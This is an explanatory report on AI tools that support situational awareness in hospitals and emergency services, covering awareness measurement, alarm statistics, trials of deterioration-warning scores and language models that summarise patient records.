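# AI support for situational awareness in health care, emergency management and public administration

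## Situational awareness and the points at which AI can support it

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The idea came from military aviation, and researchers now apply it to almost any job in which conditions change while people are deciding what to do, from nursing and firefighting to running a public health agency. Hospitals, emergency services and governments use AI tools to support it. Some estimate which patients will get worse. Others forecast floods, map buildings damaged by an earthquake, or condense several hundred incoming reports into one page for an official. All of these tools are decision support, meaning that they inform or advise the person who decides.

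The people who use AI support for situational awareness differ considerably in what they can see for themselves and how much time they have. A nurse on a hospital ward at three in the morning might have six patients. One of them, two days after surgery, is breathing slightly faster than he was at midnight, and his blood pressure has dropped a little. Neither reading is alarming by itself. The nurse can call a doctor now or check again in an hour, while the other five patients also need her. *Situation awareness in intensive care unit nurses*, a qualitative study, gives an idea of how much such a nurse has to keep track of: the patients' signs, the handover from the last shift, the equipment, the state of the ward, the protocols and the rest of the team.

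A river is rising after two days of rain, and a county emergency manager must decide before dark whether to recommend that a low-lying district evacuate. She cannot see the river from the emergency operations centre, where agencies coordinate information and resources. Her information comes from gauge readings, radio messages from fire crews, a weather forecast and some rumours.

A regional health official may have days to make a decision but still have to act before the evidence is complete. For example, two of the region's nine hospitals might report more patients with breathing trouble than usual for the season, while the laboratory results that would explain the increase are still a week away. If the official asks every hospital to postpone planned surgery and the wave of patients never comes, people will have waited for surgery unnecessarily. Experts whose views inform the *Conceptual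 Framework for Understanding Incident Management Systems During Public Health Emergencies* stressed that they frequently had to decide quickly, and often with incomplete data.

### Three levels of awareness

Most researchers still use the definition of situational awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995. She defined it as the perception of the elements in one's surroundings "within a volume of time and space", the comprehension of what they mean, and the projection of "their status in the near future". Each of these three levels can fail separately. A nurse may not notice a patient's faster breathing. She may notice both the breathing and the blood pressure but not connect them. Or she may suspect internal bleeding but wrongly expect the patient to hold out until morning. For teams, *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, describes failed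 comprehension as misunderstanding and failed projection as coordination that reacts to events instead of preparing for them.

| Level | Question | An AI tool that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is there? | A damage map, which marks the buildings that look destroyed in satellite or aerial images |
| Comprehension | What does it mean? | A language model (an AI system trained on text) that summarises a patient's record, so that a doctor can read today's symptoms against the history |
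| Projection | What comes next? | A flood forecast, which estimates how high a river will rise and when |

Tools match the levels only loosely, because many span more than one. An early warning score is a number or colour that estimates a patient's risk of getting seriously worse within a set time. It uses the patient's readings to predict what may happen, but it can leave out the middle level, comprehension. Unless the display also lists the readings responsible, the nurse learns that the risk is high but not why.

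Team members need to share some of this understanding. Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, distinguish the combined awareness of all a team's members from shared situational awareness, which is the part their individual pictures have in common. This part need not be large. For example, a fire chief and a hospital coordinator can know quite different things about a flood, as long as they agree on which bridge is closed.

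AI researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) discusses this meaning, which is a different subject.

### Measuring awareness, and what it is worth

Situational awareness is a mental state, so researchers can only measure it indirectly. Moens and colleagues reviewed 14 systematic reviews and counted 38 tools for measuring it. The best supported is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A researcher stops a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, hides the displays and asks questions about all three levels of awareness. Experts who know the whole scenario supply the correct answers, so the score measures accuracy. The recommended procedure has at least two or three stops per scenario, three to six minutes apart, with 10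 to 15 questions at each.

SAGAT detected a difference predicted by theory in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. These figures call for some caution because the favourable evidence comes from two reviews by Endsley, who devised the technique. Moens and colleagues also report a critique that her way of filtering results by statistical significance can exaggerate how well the scores predict performance.

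Self-rating takes far less effort than direct questioning. Participants score their own awareness on a scale after finishing the task. Most studies comparing the leading self-rating scale with direct questioning found no significant correlation between the two, and Moens and colleagues conclude that self-ratings mainly capture confidence. The result of the task can also affect the ratings, since people who did well may credit themselves with awareness they did not have. A survey in which staff say that a new AI tool keeps them better informed is therefore weak evidence that it does.

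Alfuraydi and Al-Moteri (2025), in *Real-time assessment of triage nurse situational awareness*, used the pausing method in two Saudi emergency departments rather than in a simulator. They interrupted 40 triage nurses, who judge how urgently each arriving patient needs care, for about 30 seconds at non-critical moments. They asked concrete questions, such as where the ECG machine was, what the patient's blood pressure was and which findings posed a threat. Half the nurses were right about the patient's information, 62.5% about its meaning and 67.5% about what was likely to follow, but only four of the 40 had a good overall score. Half had described themselves as very or extremely confident, and confidence was not significantly related to accuracy at any of these three levels.

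The sample is small and the nurses volunteered, so the percentages generalize poorly. More nurses answered correctly about the future than about the present, which is odd if each level of situational awareness builds on the one below. The reason may simply be that each pause contained three questions on perception and only one on projection. Designers of AI tools can make more use of the finding that higher workload and stress were associated with poorer perception of patient cues, although the statistical support for the effect of workload is borderline. Continuous machine monitoring could help most with detecting these cues when nurses are busy or stressed.

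Better situational awareness is associated with better performance, but not strongly. Bakdash and colleagues (2021) pooled 678 estimates of the relation from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Awareness therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). Individual effects could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since a correlation of 0.3 is commonly called medium.

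Situational awareness is only loosely linked to performance. A nurse may understand exactly what is happening but find that no doctor is free. An emergency manager may foresee a flood but lack the authority to close a road, or have the authority and use it badly. Someone with a poor picture of events can also do the right thing by following routine. Bakdash and colleagues warn that interventions which improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance. A trial of an AI tool therefore has to measure what happened to the patients or residents as well as what the staff knew.

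Some critics doubt that awareness is a single thing and regard the word as a label for a set of ordinary mental processes. Moens and colleagues relay a practical worry that, after an accident, investigators can accuse a practitioner of having "lost" awareness, which assigns blame but explains very little.

### How experienced responders decide

Experienced responders rarely make decisions by listing their options, scoring each one and taking the highest, as classical decision theory describes. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters with an average of 23 years' experience, each about one difficult incident, and examined 156 points at which the commander could have acted differently. In over 80% of them, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and went straight to the action that usually suits it.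 The researchers found any sign of a side-by-side comparison in fewer than 12%. The interviewers had probed first for deliberate comparison and considered other explanations only when they found none, so their method favoured finding comparisons. The study relied on the firefighters' memories, though mostly of fires within the past year.

Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. In this model, a commander uses cues from the scene to recognize a familiar type of situation, and with it what to expect and the usual response. If there is time, the commander imagines carrying out that response, and adjusts or replaces it if it would fail. Commanders consider options one at a time and choose the first workable one. *Integrating Disaster Response Tools for Clinical Leadership* describes the same habit among people who lead medical care in disasters.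 They make a fast and fairly crude first decision that limits the immediate threat and gives them time to collect better information.

How far people rely on recognition depends partly on the kind of decision. In *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990) followed 17 senior commanders through a large forest fire and probed 110 decision points. The commanders mostly relied on recognition for questions of firefighting, but mostly weighed several options at once for questions of organisation and negotiation, which made up 28% of the critical incidents. They could also seldom see the fire themselves and depended heavily on other people's reports. A county emergency manager bargaining for buses, or a health official weighing postponed operations against full wards, probably faces decisions more like the organisational ones than like those of a captain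 outside a burning house.

Taynor and colleagues also describe an earlier study of city fire commanders, who, when they did deliberate, thought more about what kind of situation they were in than about which action to choose. For experts under time pressure, a tool that clarifies the situation is therefore likely to be more useful than one that ranks possible actions. The same reasoning does not apply to novices, who rely less on recognising situations and more on comparing options.

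Recognition can also go wrong when a case only looks familiar. Kern, Hüttenbrenner and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Making in Emergency Response Organisations*, give the example of a 2013 fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas. The crews attacked it as they would any other building fire and did not foresee how quickly the ammonium nitrate stored there could explode. The explosion killed several of them. One clear warning about the ammonium nitrate might have changed their plan, but a screen full of sensor readings might have made matters worse. Kern and colleagues argue that raw data without help in interpreting it can add to a responder's mental load.

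### Where decision support stops

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), separated four functions that a machine can take over from a person: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A designer can independently automate each function a little or a lot. In the nurse's case, a bedside monitor gathers the readings and an early warning score analyses them. Software that proposed calling the hospital's emergency team would help choose what to do, and a pump that changed the patient's drug dose unprompted would carry out an action. Gathering information supports Endsley's level of perception, while analysis supports comprehension and projection.

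The three researchers set out a ten-step scale for the choice itself. At the first step, the computer gives no help. At the second it offers a full set of options, at the third it narrows them to a few, at the fourth it suggests one, and at the fifth it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At the sixth, the computer goes ahead unless the person objects within a limited time. Decision support ends at the fifth step, because from the sixth on the computer can act without the person's approval.

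This distinction is somewhat less clear in real tools. An alarm that singles out one patient in thirty directs the nurse's attention before she decides anything. People also sometimes follow a machine's advice when their own evidence supports a different conclusion, which researchers call automation bias.

### The arithmetic of alarms

Studies of warning tools often report four measures. Sensitivity is the share of real events that a tool flags. Specificity is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of the tool's alarms that are correct, and lead time is the time between a warning and the event.

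In a hospital with 1,000 patients, 20 of whom will deteriorate, a tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would be expected to flag 16 of those 20 patients and 98 who will not deteriorate.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deteriorates | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Patient does not | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The tool catches 16 of the 20 and raises 98 false alarms along the way. Its positive predictive value is 16 divided by 114, or 14%, so about one alarm in seven is real. The cause is the imbalance between the groups. Stable patients outnumber deteriorating ones by 49 to 1, and a tenth of a very large group swamps four-fifths of a small one. In general, with prevalence standing for the share of patients who deteriorate:

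positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Perfect sensitivity would increase the share of correct alarms only from 14% to 17%. Raising specificity from 90% to 95% would increase it to 25%. Using the original tool on a ward where 100 in 1,000 patients deteriorate would increase it further, to 47%. If a tool is reported to work well among very sick patients, a hospital should therefore expect a larger share of its alarms to be false on an ordinary ward.

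Whether 14% of alarms being correct is good enough depends on the response each alarm requires. If the nurse only has to walk over and look, 114 short visits to find 16 people in danger may be worthwhile, at least until the false alarms make her less responsive to real ones (alert fatigue). If each alarm required evacuating a town, 14% would be far too low. Many tools let users adjust the alarm threshold, but lowering it to catch more events normally produces more false alarms too.

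A correct alarm is useful only if its lead time is long enough for people to act. Twenty minutes' warning of a flood gives people time to go upstairs, and twelve hours gives a county time to evacuate a nursing home. But a long lead time can make a tool seem more useful than it is. An alarm that sounds six hours before a patient collapses has a six-hour lead time, but it gives the nurse no new information if she called the doctor an hour before it sounded.

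## Hospital scores that warn of a deteriorating patient

An early warning score helps a nurse only if several steps all work. Someone has to record the patient's readings, and a formula or model has to turn them into a score. The hospital has to set a threshold for concern, and a computer has to show the result to somebody. That person then has to do something useful that they wouldn't have done without the score. Studies of how well a score predicts test only the early steps, while trials that compare patients' outcomes test all of them. The results of those trials have so far conflicted.

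### From readings to a score

Nurses can work out the simplest scores by hand. *The National Early Warning Score* (NEWS), from the Royal College of Physicians, lists the six measurements used in the score: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, temperature, and level of consciousness or new confusion. Each measurement adds more points the further it is from normal. A patient who takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has a systolic pressure of 105 (1 point) scores 3 if nothing else adds points.

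NEWS also sets out how staff should respond to each total. Under the College's *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a patient with a total of 1 to 4 needs new readings at least every four to six hours, and the nurse decides whether to do more. At 5, the nurse must tell the medical team immediately and take readings every hour. At 7, according to *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017), the responding team must include staff with critical care skills. Anyone can check the addition and see which readings raised the total.

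A trained model gets its weights from the records of many past hospital stays. Developers mark the stays in which the patient deteriorated, and software searches for patterns that preceded the deterioration. A widely used example is the Epic Deterioration Index, from the company whose electronic health records many American hospitals use. The index combines 31 measures from the patient's record into a score between 0 and 100 and is recalculated every 15 minutes (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*).

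Hospital records contain no entry for "deterioration", so developers train their models on events that a computer can find. Gallo and colleagues list four for the Epic index: death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care, and a call to the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to a ward in an emergency. The last two are decisions by staff, so a model trained on them partly learns when staff have tended to act. It is also unclear whether more or fewer of these transfers and calls would be better, since a transfer can mean that the ward failed a patient or that it rescued one in time. This makes several of the trials hard to interpret.

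Trained models do not always predict deterioration better than scores added up by hand. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven hospitals. Of these stays, 4.6% ended in a transfer from the ward to intensive care or a death on the ward. The accuracy column below gives the chance that a score ranks a patient who is about to deteriorate above one who is not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

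| Score | Type | Accuracy | Median lead time at the high-risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI | 0.895 | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 (2017 revision of NEWS) | Points | 0.831 | 6 hours |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | AI | 0.828 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI | 0.808 | 1 hour |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points | 0.757 | 5 hours |

The lead times count missed events as zero hours, so a low figure can mean late warnings, missed events or both. At a moderate threshold, eCART, the best model, would have flagged 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations. About 17% of its alarms were correct, compared with 6% for the Epic index. Edelson and Churpek helped develop eCART, so its lead deserves independent confirmation. NEWS, which is free, also beat the Epic index.

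### From a score to a response

Hospitals using the same model can set different thresholds. Stanford Hospital chose 65 for the Epic index after finding that about one alarm in five was correct at that threshold and that the score detected about one event in five. According to Becker's Hospital Review, RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, set its red alert at 60 after adjusting for alerts that fired too readily.

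The hospital must also choose how the score reaches staff. A passive display shows it on a screen without interrupting anyone or requiring a response, while an interruptive alert goes to a named person or team and calls for a response. Staff can easily overlook a passive display on a busy night, but a wrong score there causes little disruption. An interruptive alert is harder to miss, but each false one takes somebody away from other work.

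Hospitals decide separately how staff should respond to a score. Stanford's alert included an instruction for the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist, but they did not have to change the patient's treatment. Other hospitals have added a score to the screen without changing their existing procedures. Both of the large trials described below tested a passive display that required no response.

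### The CONCERN trial

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs clearly show it. They check on the patient more often, add comments to the record or hold back a drug. Their colleagues rarely look at the resulting entries, as Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) note in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. The CONCERN early warning system (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) estimates the risk of deterioration from patterns in these entries.

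The supplement to the published trial *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples of what the model detects. In one, a nurse takes a patient's vital signs every two hours when the unit's policy is every six. In the other, a nurse withholds a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is around 60 instead of the usual 90 or so. Every hour, the software processes the last 24 hours of records and gives the patient a green, yellow or red icon for the risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours.

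The icon appears on the patient list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. Double-clicking it shows the factors behind the score and its recent trend. The developers' earlier work suggests that CONCERN can predict deterioration 42 hours earlier than other leading scores. The nurse whose behaviour is the input to the score does not gain that lead. The doctor and the other nurses could learn something from the score, so the icon mainly supports shared situational awareness.

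In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 74 units in four American hospitals, 37 to show the icon and 37 to continue as usual. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

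The hazard ratio for death was 0.644 (95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). At any given moment, a patient whose team could see the icon was about 36% less likely to die than a comparable patient whose team could not. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*, the other published gains were an 11.2% shorter stay and a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

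NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. This probably overstates the benefit slightly, because by chance the usual-care group contained 12 intensive care units and the icon group only nine, and patients in intensive care die more often. Applying the hazard ratio, which adjusts for this difference, to the 0.95% gives about one death avoided for every 300 patients. That would still be a large benefit from adding an icon to a list.

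### What the extra transfers may mean

Patients in the icon group were also 24.9% more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly (hazard ratio 1.249, confidence interval 1.093 to 1.426). Rossetti and colleagues interpret this as part of the benefit, because earlier transfer gives staff time to treat patients before they collapse. The result is consistent with that interpretation but does not prove it, since some of the additional patients might have recovered on the ward, and the icon may simply have made doctors more cautious.

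The survival analysis stopped at each patient's first serious event, so a patient who moved to intensive care and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. This way of counting could explain part of the fall in deaths. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths and about 100 more transfers among the 33,024 stays in the icon group than under usual care. The counting could explain the whole fall only if nearly all the additional transferred patients later died, which is unlikely.

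Excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders could have a similar effect. If the icon led doctors to discuss resuscitation earlier, some dying patients would have dropped out of the icon group's count. Whether this happened is conjecture. Counting all deaths in hospital, whatever came before them, would largely settle both points.

Hospitals have to find beds for the additional transfers, even if every transfer helps the patient. Liu, a physician who reviewed the trial favourably, thinks hospitals would be prudent to increase their intensive care capacity before they adopt the system.

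Patients also moved between units during their stay, which weakened the randomisation. The researchers had planned to compare whole units over time, but so many patients moved that they analysed individual stays instead. They assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If a patient spent two days in a unit with the icon, then moved to a unit without it and died there, the death could therefore be counted under usual care.

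The pandemic delayed one of the two health systems, so the trial ran from October 2020 to October 2021 at the first and over the following year at the second. This makes any difference between the systems hard to interpret, but it does not bias the main comparison, because each system had its own usual-care units in the same year. Both systems are in cities in the north-eastern United States, and a model built on how nurses there keep records may work less well where nurses keep them differently.

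### The University of Virginia trial

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested a different passive display and found no benefit. The trial covered 10,422 inpatient visits to an 85-bed heart medicine and surgery floor at the University of Virginia. The software, CoMET (Continuous Monitoring of Event Trajectories), takes most of its information from the heart monitors that many of these patients wear. It adds laboratory results and vital signs, estimates how far the patient's risk has risen, and shows how that risk changes over time.

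There were good reasons to expect the trial to succeed. *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), the trial's protocol, cites an earlier trial in more than 3,000 very small premature babies, in which displaying a risk score based on heart rate cut deaths by 20%. To prepare the ward, the researchers also held over 50 education sessions before the start and planned for research coordinators to bring up the display on ward rounds. If a score rose by two or more within three hours, the guidelines suggested that the nurse assess the patient and consider calling a doctor. The researchers expected an average nurse to see such a rise about once every three shifts.

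Keim-Malpass and colleagues randomised small groups of rooms, with or without the display, and drew new assignments every two months. The main outcome was how many hours of the first 21 days a patient spent free of death, cardiac arrest, emergency surgery, emergency intubation (a tube to support breathing) and emergency transfer to intensive care. They found no change in this outcome. Among patients who did have such an event, those with the display had more event-free hours, but the difference was not statistically significant. The score was still informative, since patients whose risk spiked stayed in hospital for 6.8 days, against 3.4 for the others.

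Clinicians moved 11% of the patients into or out of beds with the display and tended to give the sicker patients a bed with it, which suggests that they thought it was worth having. The researchers stopped counting patients when they were moved. The protocol had allowed for losing about this many patients to room changes and new assignments, but not for the losses to depend on how ill the patients were. If very sick patients left the comparison group shortly before they deteriorated, that group would look healthier than it was, which could hide a benefit of the display.

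### Why the two trials disagree

| | CONCERN | University of Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Main input | Patterns in nurses' records | Heart-monitor signals, laboratory results, vital signs |
| Display | Three-colour icon on the patient list | Risk trajectories on ward monitors, scores in the record |
| Audience | All nurses and prescribers on the unit | Nurses and doctors on the ward, including on rounds |
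| Required response | None | None, but a suggested check after a steep rise |
| Unit of randomisation | Whole hospital units | Small groups of rooms on one floor |
| Main outcomes | Death and length of stay | Hours free of death, emergency transfer and other events |

Neither trial required a response, so a passive display must be useful in at least some cases, unless chance or bias produced the whole CONCERN result. The audiences were also fairly similar. CONCERN's designers emphasise that the whole team sees the icon, but the Virginia display was visible from the hall and the central station, and its scores went into the record.

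The data source is a more promising explanation. Nurses' concern may carry information that monitors miss and that doctors may not otherwise hear. Patients on a heart ward are also already under close electronic observation, so another display has less to add. But the trial in premature babies found fewer deaths with a score based on heart rate, so physiological data can be enough in some settings. No trial has compared the two data sources using the same display, so this explanation remains conjecture. The idea that a coloured icon is easier to act on than a moving trajectory is also conjecture.

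Differences in trial design probably explain some of the disagreement. In the Virginia trial, the same nurses could care for patients with and without the display, so what they learned from it could also benefit the comparison group. CONCERN randomised whole units, which limits this kind of spillover. The Virginia trial was also about a sixth the size of CONCERN, so it was less likely to detect a change in deaths, which are rare.

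The choice of outcome may matter even more. In the Virginia trial, a patient who went to intensive care as an emergency in the 26th hour would score 25 event-free hours out of a possible 504, and a patient who died would score zero. If a display led to some patients being transferred to intensive care instead of dying, as CONCERN's results suggest, the Virginia measure would hardly change. Comparing deaths alone would avoid this problem but would need far more patients than one hospital floor can provide.

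### The Epic index with a team behind it

Two studies of the Epic Deterioration Index tested alerts that went to particular people, with a plan for what they should do. Neither randomised patients. Gallo and colleagues examined the alert at Stanford, which told a patient's nurse and doctor to meet when his score reached 65, with a method called regression discontinuity. A patient whose score peaks at 64.5 is hardly different from one whose score peaks at 65.5, but only the second sets off the alert. Near the threshold, small accidents of measurement therefore decide who gets the alert, almost as a coin toss would. The researchers plot the rate of bad outcomes against the score, fit a line on each side of 65 and measure the gap where the lines meet the threshold:

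effect at 65 = outcome rate just above 65 − outcome rate just below 65

If the alert has no effect, the rate should rise smoothly through a score of 65, because sicker patients have higher scores. A sudden drop at that score is evidence that the alert helped.

Of 9,938 patients, 963 had peak scores within seven points of the threshold of 65. The combined rate of rapid response calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold than just below it (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). When the researchers repeated the analysis on patients whose scores no clinician had seen, they found no significant gap. Age and other illnesses also did not jump at the threshold. These checks make the result more credible, but it is still imprecise. When the researchers included patients more than nine points from the threshold, the confidence interval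 included zero. The method also gives no estimate for patients with scores far from 65.

Deaths fell by an estimated 0.4 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 5.6, so the study cannot show whether the alert saved lives. The combined rate may have fallen simply because a nurse and doctor who were already meeting about a patient felt less need to call the rapid response team, and a skipped call counts as a success.

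RWJBarnabas sent its alerts straight to the rapid response team. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that, among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals, deaths fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% after it. The rapid response team went to 37.5% of these patients, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, adds that two of the hospitals were large academic centres and nine were community hospitals, so the result does not come only from specialist centres.

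The benefit measured in a before-and-after comparison includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime, such as staffing, treatments and the kinds of patient admitted. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, but adjustment can only account for differences that the hospitals recorded. The researchers attribute the benefit to a package of staff training, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls to the team. Their study cannot separate the model's contribution from the rest, and some of the gain might have come from sending critical care staff to more patients, however those patients were chosen.

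Escalation fell at Stanford and rose at RWJBarnabas, and both groups of researchers reported success. *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, a review of monitoring on ordinary wards, also found mixed results. Of the eight studies that counted rapid response calls, calls fell in five, rose in two and did not change significantly in one. A hospital that judges its score by the number of escalations should decide beforehand whether it wants that number to rise or fall.

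The Epic index was among the weaker scores in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, yet both programmes built on it reported gains. Even an accurate score can achieve very little if staff don't respond to it. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a machine-learning score in emergency departments predicted outcomes at least as well as clinicians' intuition and better than the standard scores, but it changed the treatment plan of one patient in 644. Doctors have little reason to change a patient's treatment when a score matches what they already suspect.

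### An alert that lowered mortality, and the wider record

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), a randomised trial with 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients, found fewer deaths with an interruptive alert. An AI model examined each patient's electrocardiogram, the tracing of the heart's electrical activity. When it predicted a high risk of death, the physician received a report and a warning message. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.99, so the upper limit was just below 1, the value that would mean no effect.

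The benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk tracings, where an effective alert should make a difference, and these patients also received more intensive care. In this group, 0.2% of patients died of cardiac causes with the alert and 2.4% without it. A twelvefold difference seems too large for a warning message to produce, and the confidence interval is very wide. The trial provides stronger evidence for a modest fall in deaths overall, but it doesn't show which of the doctors' actions produced it.

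Such results are uncommon. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. Half tested AI and half tested other computerised decision support. In eight of the ten, the tools improved some part of the care process, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed protocols. Only two trials reported fewer deaths. Staff can respond sooner without changing the outcome if earlier treatment makes little difference or the patient would have been treated in time anyway.

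The evidence from ordinary wards comes from weaker study designs but also suggests a benefit. *Effects of Real-Time Automated Clinical Deterioration Alert and Trigger Systems* (Chua, Azimirad and Chia, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of automatic alerts that reach staff beyond the bedside nurse, only two of which were randomised. Cardiac arrests fell by 40% in pooled data from two before-and-after studies. Deaths fell by an estimated 20%, but the data were also compatible with a small increase.

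### Why grouping patients by response misleads

Some studies try to measure the value of alerts by comparing patients whose alerts staff acted on with patients whose alerts they did not. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison at a Korean university hospital that used DeepCARS, software that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from four vital signs. DeepCARS flagged 2,906 of 35,627 ward admissions in 2023. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of the flagged patients within 24 hours (the AI-guided group) but not the other 1,497 (the usual-care group). In the AI-guided group, 1.06% had a cardiac arrest on the ward and 1.70% died in hospital, compared with 2.07% and 2.74% in the usual-care group.

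A gap like this can appear even if responding does no good. Suppose 1,000 patients set off an alert and 20 of them will have a cardiac arrest within the next 24 hours, at evenly spread times. Staff plan to visit half the patients, each exactly 12 hours after the alert, and the visits have no effect. Ten of the arrests are among the 500 patients due for a visit. Five of these happen before the visit, so those five patients are counted in the group without a response.

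| | Patients | Arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responded | 495 | 5 | 1.0% |
| Staff did not respond | 505 | 15 | 3.0% |

The useless visits seem to prevent two-thirds of the arrests because patients enter the first group only if they stay well until someone arrives. Researchers call this error immortal time bias. The example doesn't show how large the bias was in Korea, but Park and colleagues' survival curves have the same weakness. They measure survival from the response in one group and from the alert in the other, so the dangerous hours between alert and response count only against usual care.

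The groups also differed in other ways. The rapid response team worked from seven in the morning to six in the evening on weekdays, and many of the patients without a response had entered hospital outside those hours, when fewer staff were available. Patients without a response were two years older on average and had worse scores on admission, although their NEWS totals were slightly better when the alert fired. The researchers adjusted for age, admission score and day of the week, among other things, but had no data on patients' other illnesses.

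Park and colleagues also found that arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff took 20 to 24 hours to respond as when they took less than four. Delay may well be harmful, but staff may also have responded late because the patient had only then begun to collapse.

A fairer comparison defines both groups before anyone can respond to an alert. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study in which the software generated alerts for all 2,740 patients but sent them to staff for only one group. Follow-up can then start at the same point for every patient, though that study did not randomise patients either. The Korean researchers are now randomising by ward or hospital. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets out a stepped-wedge trial, in which every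 site starts without the software and switches it on at a randomly assigned time.

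## Language models that read patient records and check clinicians' plans

A deterioration score reduces a patient's record to one number. A language model can also read the free-text notes, where doctors and nurses record what the patient told them, what they suspect and why they chose a treatment. It can therefore give a clinician reasons as well as a warning, which helps with comprehension, the level of situational awareness that scores often don't support.

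Studies of these models measure three different outcomes: the model's accuracy alone, the clinician's accuracy when using it, and the patient's health. As with deterioration scores, success on one does not guarantee success on the next. Models now do well on their own, and clinicians who use them often make better assessments, but the evidence that patients are healthier as a result is still weak.

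### From the record to an answer

Each time the model runs, software copies text from the record into a prompt, which also contains the instructions. The text from a single clinic visit is short enough to copy in full. AI Consult, a tool used at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, sends OpenAI's GPT-4o everything the clinician has entered about the visit, except details that identify the patient. The prompt also includes a summary of the relevant guidelines and some examples of good responses.

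A patient with a long illness may have thousands of pages of notes, so the software has to select which parts to give the model. It can take recent documents of certain kinds, such as the last discharge letter and this week's blood results, or search for passages close in meaning to the clinician's question. The model cannot use anything the software leaves out.

An important fact can go missing because nobody recorded it, the software did not select it, or the model left it out of the summary. The model can also invent facts, which researchers call hallucinating, mostly when it fills a gap with something plausible. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from an early version of AI Consult. The model read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also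 stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the note did not mention hydration.

Some tools link each statement to the passage it came from so the reader can check it. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a similar method in which evaluators divide the output into single statements and compare each with the source text. Links help only if clinicians follow them, and *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians sometimes rely on wrong answers that come with citations. Checking each statement can reveal invented facts but not omitted ones, because an omitted fact leaves no statement to check.

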